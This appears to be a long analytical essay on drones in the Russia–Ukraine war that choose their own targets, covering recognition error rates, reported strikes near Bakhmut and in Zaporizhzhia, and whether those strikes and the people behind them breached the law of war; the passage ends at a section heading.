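A drone that chooses its own target finds its way by matching the ground below against stored images. It then compares objects on the ground with patterns learned in training and attacks if the match is close enough. Both armies in Ukraine routinely use parts of this process to help pilots, but drones that complete the whole process without a pilot still seem to be rare.

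### From launch to attack

A drone without GPS or a data link first has to reach its search area by matching the terrain to stored pictures. This can fail if snow covers the fields or shelling has changed them since the pictures were taken. Brian Streem, whose company makes such navigation systems for Ukraine, stressed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that dozens of other components also have to work.

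A navigation error can endanger civilians as well as waste the drone. The operator may have chosen the area because it held enemy soldiers and few civilians, but a drone that has drifted a couple of kilometres may carry out the same search over a village.

In the search area, recognition software marks the objects in the drone's video and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "tank". Developers train the software on many labelled pictures, from which it learns the visual patterns typical of each class. It has no information about what a truck is for or who is driving it.

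The software misses some targets. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels across. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that software trained on footage of Russian tanks still missed many things that people could see. An enemy can also cause misses deliberately. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, said that Russia repainted its aircraft and laid tyres on them after Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025.

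The software can also pick out the wrong object. A Ukrainian soldier called Illia said in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) that he had seen AI guidance lock onto targets whether or not they were civilian vehicles. The software may have been working as designed, because a family's car looks the same as a car full of soldiers. Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) notes that Russian troops have carried out assaults in civilian cars. Drones will ignore those assaults unless developers include cars in the target classes, which may lead the drones to attack any driver in the area.

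The software gives each object a confidence score. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company that works with Ukraine, showed pictures to Euromaidan Press in which each Russian vehicle had a percentage above it. Distant vehicles scored lower, and some in the foreground reached 90%.

A score of 90% reflects how well the picture fits the patterns the software has learned. It is a reliable estimate of the chance that the software is right only if developers have checked its scores against real results in similar conditions. A combine harvester can get a high score as a tank if the training pictures included no harvesters.

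Before launch, people set the minimum score the drone needs to attack. A lower threshold means the drone will hit more wrong objects, while a higher one means it will pass over more real targets and may run out of power without attacking anything. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong strike is compared with a wasted drone, which is not an engineering question.

When an object passes the threshold, the drone locks onto it and dives, much as it would under terminal guidance. The lock can slip onto something else, for example when one truck overtakes another. The situation can also change after the drone locks on. If a child runs up to the truck, a pilot watching video might steer away, but without a data link nobody can intervene, and the drone will turn away only if its developers prepared the software for that situation.

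### Why the same software does worse in a town

Even software that makes few mistakes per object can be wrong about many of the objects it picks. In a hypothetical example, the software detects 90% of military objects and mistakes 5% of other objects for military ones. It searches an area with 20 military objects and 200 others, such as cars, tractors and sheds. It flags 18 military objects and wrongly flags 10 others, so 10 of its 28 picks, or 36%, are wrong.

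A town might have 2,000 civilian objects and the same 20 military ones. The same software still finds 18 of the 20, but now it also flags 100 civilian objects, so about 85% of the objects it flags are civilian.

In general, if there are M military objects and N non-military ones, and the software detects a share d of the military objects and mistakes a share f of the others for military ones, the proportion of wrong picks is fN / (fN + dM). The table also includes a nearly empty stretch of front line with 10 non-military objects.

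| Search area | Military objects | Other objects | Correct picks | Wrong picks (average) | Share of picks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty front line | 20 | 10 | 18 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Farmland | 20 | 200 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Town | 20 | 2,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |

A higher threshold reduces wrong picks but makes the software miss more military objects. If it cut the share of civilian objects mistaken for military ones from 5% to 1%, and detection from 90% to 60%, the software would make 12 correct picks and 20 wrong ones in the town. About 63% of its picks would still be wrong, and it would miss eight military objects instead of two. To get the share of wrong picks in the town down to 10% while still detecting 90% of military objects, the software could mistake only one civilian object in 1,000, instead of one in 20.

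Launching more drones doesn't average out the errors, because drones with the same software will tend to mistake the same bus for a military vehicle. If a drone has strayed over a town with no military objects, any target it picks there will be wrong.

Much of the front in Ukraine is closer to the first row of the table. Analysts describe a zone in which exploding drones can kill anyone on foot or in a vehicle, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. The zone is wider than the range of standard artillery, about 18 miles. The Bakhmut test reportedly took place in such an area, so the drones may have had few civilian objects to confuse with military ones. But the front also contains wrecks, decoys and the attacker's own vehicles. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed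 tanks, so software that recognises tanks by their shape poses a serious risk of friendly fire.

Nobody has published the miss rate or false-alarm rate for the drones used near Bakhmut or in Zaporizhzhia. The available figures measure other things. Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that AI detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). He was referring to software that analyses battlefield video for the army's command system. Without that software's false-alarm rate, one can't tell how many of its detections are wrong.

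The Lieber Institute cites estimates that AI raised the share of Ukraine's FPV drone strikes that succeed from 30–50% to around 80%. A pilot has usually chosen the target in these strikes, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the software would choose. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks for how AI drones perform in battle. If the makers lack such tests, commanders may not know the error rates either.

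### Are these drones unpredictable black boxes?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz bases part of his legal argument on a description of the technology. He writes that many AI weapons are black boxes, citing a 2020 UNIDIR report. He adds that machine-learning systems adapt in real time and can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, which he calls "emergent" behaviour. He concludes that nobody can fully predict or explain these systems' choices in advance.

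Recognition software is partly a black box. It makes decisions using a very large number of numerical values set in training, and an engineer usually can't tell from them why it mistook a particular shed for a truck. But some important details are easy to inspect. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes readable code from Zaporizhzhia that showed what the drone was meant to look for, though not why it would pick one object over another.

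Software can also be opaque and still fairly predictable, because engineers can test it on thousands of pictures and measure how often it goes wrong without understanding any single mistake. But these measurements hold only for conditions like those in the test. A drone tested on summer footage may perform much worse in snow, and an enemy can deliberately create untested conditions by repainting vehicles.

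The claim about adapting in real time is more doubtful. A drone can react to its camera images without learning during the flight, and one that explodes on its first target couldn't learn much from the result. Developers normally train recognition software beforehand and load a finished version, and nothing published suggests that the drones in either incident worked differently. Castellanos-Jankiewicz himself writes later in the article that the models learn beforehand what a target category looks like.

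The learning takes place between flights. Hipp says his company's model improves with every mission, and Tsvok told The Strategist that developers must update AI systems constantly. This creates a problem, because the version an army launches in July may differ from the one it tested in May. But people make each change and can test the new version before using it.

For emergent behaviour, the article links to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps away. Eventually the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it over the walls,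 which the researchers had not expected.

The agents could discover these tricks because they had many possible actions, a goal and an enormous number of attempts. Recognition software has none of these during a flight. It receives a picture and produces labels and scores, which the rest of the drone's program uses, so it can't invent a new way of achieving a goal. It can still make unforeseen mistakes. For instance, if most trucks in the training pictures were on dirt roads, the software might learn to respond to the road instead of the truck.

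The experiment would be more relevant to some other designs. Euromaidan Press describes an "agentic" approach, in which developers give the AI a task without specifying how to do it. Surprising behaviour could also arise in a swarm whose drones respond to one another. No public evidence shows that the drones near Bakhmut or in Zaporizhzhia were of either kind.

Drones like these are unpredictable mainly because whoever launches one doesn't know which objects will pass under its camera. Whoever lays a landmine doesn't know who will set it off either, even though its mechanism is easy to understand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doesn't need emergent behaviour to argue that no human chose the particular victim, and his argument would be stronger without it.

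### How far has each side gone?

Terminal guidance is the part of this technology that both armies use at scale. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that machine vision had until then been used at scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Tsvok told The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use at the front. The cheapest version of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module costs $150.

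These figures don't measure the number of autonomous weapons. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an "autonomous drone" with the TFL-1 module. But when soldiers use the module only for terminal guidance, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon. Most drones have even less independence. Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026) reports that pilots still flew most of them.

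Reports on Ukraine's Hornet drones differ on how autonomous they are. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion piece, describes Hornets that struck supply routes around Mariupol in June "all without human intervention". The Strategist describes only "autonomous terminal lock guidance", which helps the Hornet get through jamming. The Strategist's description is more specific and probably more accurate. The opinion piece also overstates a UN panel's report on Libya, claiming the panel found that a Turkish drone had attacked soldiers without any human decision.

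Fedorov's statement is the best evidence that Ukraine has gone beyond terminal guidance. In an interview that the *New York Times* published on 31 July 2026, shortly after he lost his post as minister, he described a drone that chooses targets autonomously and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. His former post put him in a position to know. Meduza noted in late August that there had been no reports of deaths from these strikes.

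Ukrainian officials date Russia's trials in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, but there were earlier signs. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and describes it as a strike drone that identifies and selects targets by itself. It describes the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, similarly.

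Descriptions like these usually show, at most, what a drone can do, not how Russia uses it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist, said Russia already makes extensive use of new Geran and Molniya variants that combine target recognition with terminal guidance, according to The Strategist. But these variants also have mesh networking, in which nearby drones relay a signal to one another, so an operator could still be choosing their targets. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas an operator could use, so the evidence that they acted autonomously is much stronger.

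Before Fedorov's statement and the findings from Zaporizhzhia, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. But one of the drone developers it interviewed said that both sides already had the capability, though they weren't using it widely, and he expected use to grow within 18 months. "Not yet reliable enough to use at scale" would have been a better summary of the interviews. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such drones still had not arrived, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

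By late 2026, both armies had apparently tried out drones that choose their own targets, but neither was known to depend on them. Nobody outside the two armies can count these attacks, partly because the same drone may have one mode in which a pilot marks the target and another in which the software finds it.

### Ukraine's rule and the case for autonomy

Ukraine says that a human makes the final decision. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. But the same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules are internal instructions, which the ministry could change without a new law. In 2025, Kateryna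 Bondar of CSIS said that Ukraine had only a white paper on military AI, with no legal force, according to AI Frontiers.

The trials in Crimea seem to conflict with the rule, because a person can't verify a target in the final stage if the drone has no connection to anyone. Either the ministry exempts trials, even when they are real strikes, or the rule is looser than UNITED24 Media describes.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that such a rule achieves much. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine, which makes human control an illusion. His objection applies more strongly to an officer who approves a stream of computer-generated targets than to an FPV pilot who has found a truck on the video and uses software only for the last seconds of flight.

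The Ukrainian advocates of autonomy base their case on the fact that Ukraine is fighting a larger country that invaded it. Tsvok told Gatopoulos and Arhirova, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." Fedorov emphasizes soldiers' lives and wants robots and drones to take over the fighting "wherever possible", according to NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*.

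Ukraine is short of soldiers, and skilled drone pilots are hard to replace. A developer who makes drones for the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomy could let one operator strike several targets at once. Operators could also launch from further away, which matters because Russia prioritizes killing them. Azhnyuk told NPR that much greater capabilities "can make you 10,000 times more effective", though he sells AI drones and gave no basis for the number.

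Advocates also argue that Ukrainian restraint would not stop Russia. One Ukrainian pilot told the Lieber Institute that if Ukraine fell behind, the Russians might overtake it, and "they do not care how many innocent people they kill".

Much of this supports terminal guidance, with a person still choosing the target. Tsvok said the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". The shortage of pilots is a better reason to let software choose, as is jamming that cuts the link before anyone has found a target. Tsvok also told Hunder that AI systems could eventually work faster than people, who would then slow decisions down.

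Some Ukrainian soldiers want people to keep choosing the targets. A drone commander in the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade told the Lieber Institute that AI targeting should only guide munitions to coordinates that people have already programmed, because something could always go wrong. A drone pilot said the pilot must identify the target first, then let the software complete the strike if manual control fails. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned the UN that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

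## Did the two attacks break the law of war?

If the published accounts are accurate, the Zaporizhzhia strike very probably broke the law of war, and would have done so even with a pilot at the controls. The Bakhmut test is harder to judge. Its reported victims were enemy soldiers, whom Ukraine could lawfully attack, so its legality depends on what the operators checked before launch and what the drones could recognise.

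### Soldiers near Bakhmut

In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari analyses the test as if the story were true. Sari argues that if the operators made sure before launch that no civilians were in the area, the drones did not need to tell soldiers from civilians, because the operators had already done so. In that case, the drones were also less autonomous than the news reports suggested.

Michael Schmitt (2013), a law professor at the US Naval War College, made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban. He wrote that an army may use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets to attack a tank formation in a remote desert, but not along a road with both military and civilian traffic.

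Nobody has said publicly whether the operators near Bakhmut checked for civilians. Sari accepts that long stretches of the front have practically no civilians, but notes that the reporting doesn't establish that this was true of the test area.

A check of the Bakhmut test area before the attack was probably feasible. Schmitt gives the example of sending an uncrewed aircraft to narrow down the enemy's position before launching an autonomous weapon. An army can skip this if the risk to the aircraft is too great or if it needs the aircraft more elsewhere. Piloted drones flew over the test area after the attack, so the operators may well have been able to send one beforehand. They also needed a reliable way to keep the ten drones inside the area, since checking it would not protect anyone outside.

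Sari sees three problems even if there were no civilians: target verification, the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, and damage to civilian property.

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, verifying a target includes checking whether it has special protection, as an army ambulance does. Sari also applies this duty to soldiers who are *hors de combat*. Since the operators could not verify targets that nobody had yet chosen, Sari concludes that the drones had to be able to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, and that using them without this ability broke the law.

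A defender of the test could answer that artillery crews don't meet this standard either. A crew shelling a trench can't tell whether a soldier in it was badly wounded a minute ago, but the shelling can still be lawful. Article 41 of the Protocol protects soldiers whom the attacker recognises, or should in the circumstances recognise, as out of the fight. The operators near Bakhmut had no video, so they could not recognise anyone as out of the fight.

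But a drone that hunts people differs from a shell, which a crew fires at a position it believes the enemy is using at that moment. The drone uses a camera to approach one person, perhaps well after the fighting there has stopped, and a pilot viewing the person from the same distance might see that they were lying wounded. The ICRC also holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. The operators had piloted drones available, and they were running a test, not responding to an emergency. Ukraine's best answer would be that jamming made a video link impossible, so nobody could have looked more closely.

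Sari's objection is therefore strong if the drones were searching for people, but weaker if they were searching only for trucks, because soldiers riding in an army truck are ordinary targets. Even then, the software would have needed to avoid ambulances.

The ICRC goes further than Sari, whose reasoning would allow a sufficiently capable drone to verify its own targets. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. In its August 2026 working paper, it found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations.

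### "Everything will be dead"

Article 40 of the Protocol bans denial of quarter. Sari asks whether an army that sends out drones unable to recognise a surrender is fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If it is, launching them is unlawful even if no soldier tries to surrender.

Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything will be dead" seems to support the charge. If it was literally true, the drones would have killed even a soldier with raised hands, and the operators would have known this when they launched them.

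It is weak evidence, though. He was describing the drones' effectiveness about two years after the test and was plainly exaggerating, and nobody has published the operators' orders. Wanting to kill every enemy soldier in a position is not in itself a denial of quarter, because an artillery crew may want the same.

Here too, the ICRC says only that using such weapons "may" violate the rule, depending on the circumstances. It considers the danger greatest when an army uses them in swarms or otherwise at scale. An army that regularly cleared trenches with hundreds of these drones would be much closer to fighting without quarter than one that launched ten of them once. The published facts about the test give reason to ask whether it broke the rule, but they don't prove that it did.

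Sari's third problem is proportionality. Houses, barns and farm machinery remain civilian property after their owners have fled, and a drone attacking a soldier may damage them. Sari argues that the drone had to be able to weigh this damage against the military advantage, or at least recognise the risk and hold off.

This question is the easiest of the three to answer, because people could have made the assessment before launch. Schmitt suggests that operators could set a conservative limit on civilian harm in advance for each type of target. A small quadcopter can carry only a small charge, so the operators could estimate the worst damage it was likely to do to an empty house. That damage would seldom be excessive compared with the advantage of killing enemy soldiers or destroying their truck. The estimate would be less reliable if a strike could set fire to a fuel store or a whole street.

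### A gas station in Zaporizhzhia

A gas station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective if, for example, army vehicles refuel there and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at that time. No published account mentions military use of the station that Russia attacked on 6 July, and Russia has not tried to justify the strike.

Some lawyers would count more objects as military. Schmitt notes that a US naval handbook includes objects that sustain a country's war effort, such as oil exports, and that this is controversial. Even on the American view, Russia would struggle to justify attacking a gas station without evidence that Ukraine's army used it. A gas station mostly sells fuel to local drivers and doesn't fund a large part of a war, as oil exports can.

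Ukrainian Photographers (2026), a photography site that chronicled Russian attacks, lists two more gas stations damaged in the Mykolaiv region on the same day. Together with the other attacks on gas stations that summer, this suggests that Russian planners treated them as a category of target. The ICRC rejects classifying a whole category of objects as targets unless they are military by nature. If the human planners did not consider whether each station was serving the army, they made the same mistake that critics fear software will make.

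If the station was serving only civilians, Russia attacked a civilian object, which is unlawful whether a pilot or a computer steers the drone. That attack would have been unlawful even without the three deaths. To show that anyone committed a crime, a prosecutor must also prove the mental element.

Even if army trucks did refuel there, Russia would still have had to weigh the advantage of destroying the station against the expected harm to civilians. A propane explosion on a weekday morning endangers customers, staff and people in nearby buildings. According to The Insider, the building that the drone failed to get round was near the station. The planners could see from a map that homes were close by.

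Russia would also have had to take feasible precautions. *Principle of precautions*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, explains that attackers must take more care when the risk to civilians is higher. Several precautions look feasible here. Russia could have attacked at night, when there would have been fewer customers, or chosen a route that avoided apartment buildings. If it wanted to cut the army's fuel supply, it could have looked for a military depot away from homes. Article 57 requires attackers to choose the target least dangerous to civilians when several offer a similar military advantage.

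Article 57 also requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Russia is not known to have warned anyone about this attack. Ukraine's own air raid alerts are a poor substitute because they are on too often for people to judge from them when to stay away from a gas station. The regional governor, quoted by OSW (2026), a think tank in Warsaw, said alerts were active in the Zaporizhzhia region about 90% of the time. Russia could argue that a specific warning would have alerted the air defences, and the exception may well cover that.

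Whether Russia's choice of weapon was lawful is less clear. Schmitt argues that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, achieve the same military result and pose no significant risk to its operator. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, but Ukrainian jamming could have cut the link. Russia also attacks the city with guided bombs, which carry far more explosive than a Molniya, so the autonomous drone may have been less dangerous than Russia's usual alternative. That would not excuse the attack if Russia could have waited for a safer time or not attacked at all.

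### Was it indiscriminate to test the drone over homes?

Using an experimental weapon in battle is not automatically indiscriminate, since every weapon has a first use and tests on a range can't reproduce everything an enemy will do. Sari cites the British military manual, under which a weapon must have at least a reasonable probability of hitting its intended target. Whether an attack is indiscriminate also depends on the conditions, since a missile that is accurate in daylight may perform badly at night.

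Schmitt illustrates this with Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Firing them towards cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles could not reliably hit those objectives.

A Molniya is far more accurate than a Scud when it works, and the one that killed the three civilians came down close to its target. Whether the attack was lawful depends on how often such drones failed. Russia had reportedly been testing them in the city since May, but nobody outside the Russian military has the results. If Russian crews knew by July that many of the drones hit buildings or came down without exploding, sending another one over homes is hard to defend. If nearly all the earlier flights had gone as planned, the crash looks more like the kind of accident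 that can happen with any aircraft.

Having no test results wouldn't help Russia's case. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what else might trigger it. An army that doesn't know whether its drone can clear an apartment building should find out over empty ground. Even if only a real city offered real jamming and air defences, as Russia might say, that would be a reason to test there eventually, but it wouldn't justify starting there with live explosives.

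The charge of indiscriminate attack matters mainly if the station was a military objective. If it was civilian, Russia had no right to aim at it, and greater accuracy would not have made the strike lawful.

### Must a weapon's choices be fully predictable?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a broader claim that, if correct, would mean both attacks were unlawful. He writes that the choices of machine-learning weapons "cannot be fully predicted or explained ahead of time". He says the law requires such prediction and explanation, and links to Article 57.

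Attackers can comply with Article 57 and still be wrong about what they hit, because its wording assumes that they act with incomplete knowledge. It requires them to "do everything feasible" to verify targets, and the accepted definition of feasible includes both humanitarian and military considerations. The proportionality rule covers harm that "may be expected", and attackers must call off an attack when "it becomes apparent" that something is wrong.

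Requiring full prediction would also outlaw weapons that nearly everybody accepts. An artillery crew can't predict where each shell will land or who will be there, but it can know how widely its shells usually scatter. People aren't fully predictable either. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. He concludes that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, from both people and machines.

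Article 51, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks, is a better legal basis for Castellanos-Jankiewicz's concern. The ICRC relies on this prohibition when it compares using a weapon that its user can't understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It generally asks that users understand enough to be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require users to predict the weapon's effects fully.

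The ICRC is most worried about complex swarms with emergent behaviour and weapons that continue to learn after launch. It thinks machine-learning swarms of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This supports Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument in principle, but neither attack is known to have involved such weapons.

The people who launched simpler drones needed good grounds for their expectations of what the drones would do. They needed to know what the software recognised, how often it was wrong in similar conditions, and what else was in the area.

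The ICRC and Schmitt disagree about when a weapon is unlawful in itself. For the ICRC, it is unlawful if there are any normal or expected circumstances in which an army couldn't use it lawfully. For Schmitt, it is unlawful only if there are no circumstances, within its intended use, in which an army could aim it properly. Suppose a drone can't recognise civilians, but its makers intend it for both cities and empty battlefields. It would be unlawful under the ICRC's test because an army couldn't use it lawfully in cities, but it would pass Schmitt's because an army could still aim it properly on an empty battlefield.

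The disagreement matters more to governments deciding whether to buy such a drone than it does in judging a particular attack. Schmitt agrees that an army must not use a drone like this where civilians and soldiers are mixed. The ICRC does not want to prohibit every autonomous weapon, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Schmitt was also writing about weapons that he said were still at the design stage. He expected sensors that could identify a child and algorithms that could measure how much doubt there was about a target. The cheap cameras and recognition software in the reported drones are probably much less capable. His general argument that autonomous weapons can be lawful is persuasive, but it doesn't show that these drones were. Heller (2025) continued the wider dispute in the same journal, answering critics of autonomous weapons in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of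 Autonomous Weapons*.

The ICRC's interpretation does not bind states, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz could fairly argue that a new treaty should settle how predictable a weapon must be. Article 57 does not already require full prediction.

### Did anyone review the drones first?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons during their "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so a state can't avoid the review by calling an attack a one-off test. The article binds Russia and Ukraine, which are both parties to the Protocol, but places no duty on private manufacturers.

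States outside the Protocol, including the United States, have a narrower duty. Schmitt argues that customary law requires them to review a new weapon before using it, though not necessarily while developing it. According to Schmitt, lawyers disagree about whether these states must also review new tactics. Parties to the Protocol must review both new weapons and new tactics. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as codifying the older duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith.

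Schmitt and the ICRC agree that a significant modification requires another review. Software that lets a drone choose its own target is clearly significant, so adding it to the quadcopter or the Molniya would require another review, even though neither was a new kind of aircraft. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks reviewers should be able to say, before a swarm flies, where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. Applied to a single drone, this standard would mean reviewing its autonomous mode separately, even if the army had already approved the same aircraft for use by pilots.

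Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure, as the ICRC notes in its guide to weapons reviews, and it doesn't require states to publish the results. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is known to have published a review of these drones, but that doesn't prove a breach, because they may have carried out reviews in secret. If either state skipped the review, it broke Article 36 even if its attack was otherwise lawful.

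A review would not make every later attack lawful. According to Schmitt, reviewers consider the weapon's intended use, not the proportionality of a particular strike. They might reasonably have approved the Molniya's software for attacking tanks at an isolated military fuel depot, but that approval wouldn't cover an attack on a gas station in a city.

### What evidence would settle the remaining questions?

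The attack on the gas station is the clearest breach. To defend the attack, Russia would have to show that the station was serving Ukrainian forces. It would then have to explain why it attacked in the morning, near homes, with an experimental drone. Russia has the trial results since May, which would show how likely a crash was. The planned route would show whether the operators tried to avoid the apartment building, and Ukrainian investigators may be able to recover it if the fatal drone's computer is readable.

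The published facts do not establish a breach near Bakhmut. The most useful missing evidence is the list of target classes. If the drones were searching only for military vehicles, and the operators had good reason to believe that no civilians were present, the test was probably lawful. If the drones were searching for people, Ukraine would need to show that the software could recognise soldiers who were surrendering or badly wounded, or that no better check was feasible. Nothing published suggests that the software could recognise such soldiers in 2024. Ukraine has also not released the operators' orders or any reconnaissance from before the launch, which would show what the operators knew about the area.

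## Can a person be punished when the machine chose the target?

A court can punish people for what they chose before launch, even if software made the final choice. Whoever sent a drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia may have committed a war crime, regardless of what its software did during the flight. Convicting anyone for the three deaths would be much harder, because no published evidence shows that anyone intended them or was sure they would happen.

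### Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument

According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the law of war treats each attack as the product of one human decision. That doesn't fit a drone flying behind enemy lines while jamming cuts it off from its pilot. In that case, he writes, human agency is "severed from the drone's decision matrix".

Once nobody can steer or watch the drone, people's liability can depend only on what they did before launch. At that point they hadn't seen the target. They had loaded software trained to recognise a category of target, and nobody had shown it the specific object the drone would hit.

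Citing Article 30 of the Rome Statute, he says that a criminal conviction requires human intent tied to a specific attack, and he asks of the Zaporizhzhia strike, "Who intended those deaths?" A commander whose system "kills unforeseeably in an unobserved window" is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. He accepts that the attack could still break the law of war, for instance the duty to verify targets, but thinks that nobody would answer for it.

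His second argument is meant to hold even if courts could blame commanders. He writes that people at war have handed so much of their thinking to machines that the soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction". He points to American drone pilots in the war on terror, whose part in command decisions became diluted in a large technical system. He also cites a 2019 US Army report that judged neural, eye and hearing enhancements feasible by mid-century.

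He is right that only acts before launch can count when a drone has no data link. But people who plant a time bomb also do everything in advance, and that doesn't make them hard to convict. Any difficulty must come from the law on the accused's state of mind.

### What must a prosecutor prove?

Russia never joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can try Russians for crimes in Ukraine because Ukraine has been a member since January 2025.

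Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can convict anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and anyone who orders it. It can also convict those who help in order to make the crime easier, and those who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The court can try only human beings, so it can't try the company that made the weapon.

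Three war crimes in Article 8 matter most here. The first two are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and intentionally directing one against civilian objects. The third is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected. The word "clearly" makes this third crime narrower than the ordinary rule of proportionality, so an attack can be disproportionate without being criminal.

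Article 30 defines the mental element. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

These articles don't require the accused to have picked out a particular victim. Someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded market, for example, doesn't know who will be standing next to it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators chose a category and not a victim, but many convicted war criminals have done the same, and choosing a category is evidence of guilt if the category is civilian.

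An operator who chose a lawful category of target is harder to convict when the software hit something else. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack vehicles on a road that both soldiers and civilians use, and it destroys a family's car. The operator's guilt depends on what he or she thought would happen.

| State of mind | What the operator thought | Enough under the Rome Statute? | Enough under Additional Protocol I? |
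|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted the drone to hit civilian cars | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Wanted to hit army trucks, but was practically certain that it would attack civilian cars too | Yes | Yes |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Thought it might well attack a civilian car, and accepted that | Disputed | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk, hoped for the best and launched without good reason | No, on the usual reading | Yes, on the usual reading |
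| Negligence | Never considered the risk, though a careful operator would have | No | No |

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) draw these distinctions in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. They warn that legal systems define these terms differently, and that the line between *dolus eventualis* and recklessness has long been disputed.

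*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), an article on the international law blog Justice in Conflict, takes the strict view of the Rome Statute. It relies on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, in which the court declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk (*dolus eventualis*). But Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and some lawyers argue that the word "intentionally" in Article 8 does provide otherwise and covers *dolus eventualis*.

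Article 85 of Additional Protocol I uses a broader word, requiring that the attacker acted "wilfully". Under the ICRC's commentary, this includes a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but not negligence. That tribunal has closed, but Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol, and national courts can apply the same standard.

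Even with the broader word, an attack is a crime under Article 85 only if it causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute has no such requirement for the crimes of attacking civilians or civilian objects. For disproportionate attacks, Article 85 also requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive harm, so recklessness about the harm would not be enough.

### The case for an accountability gap

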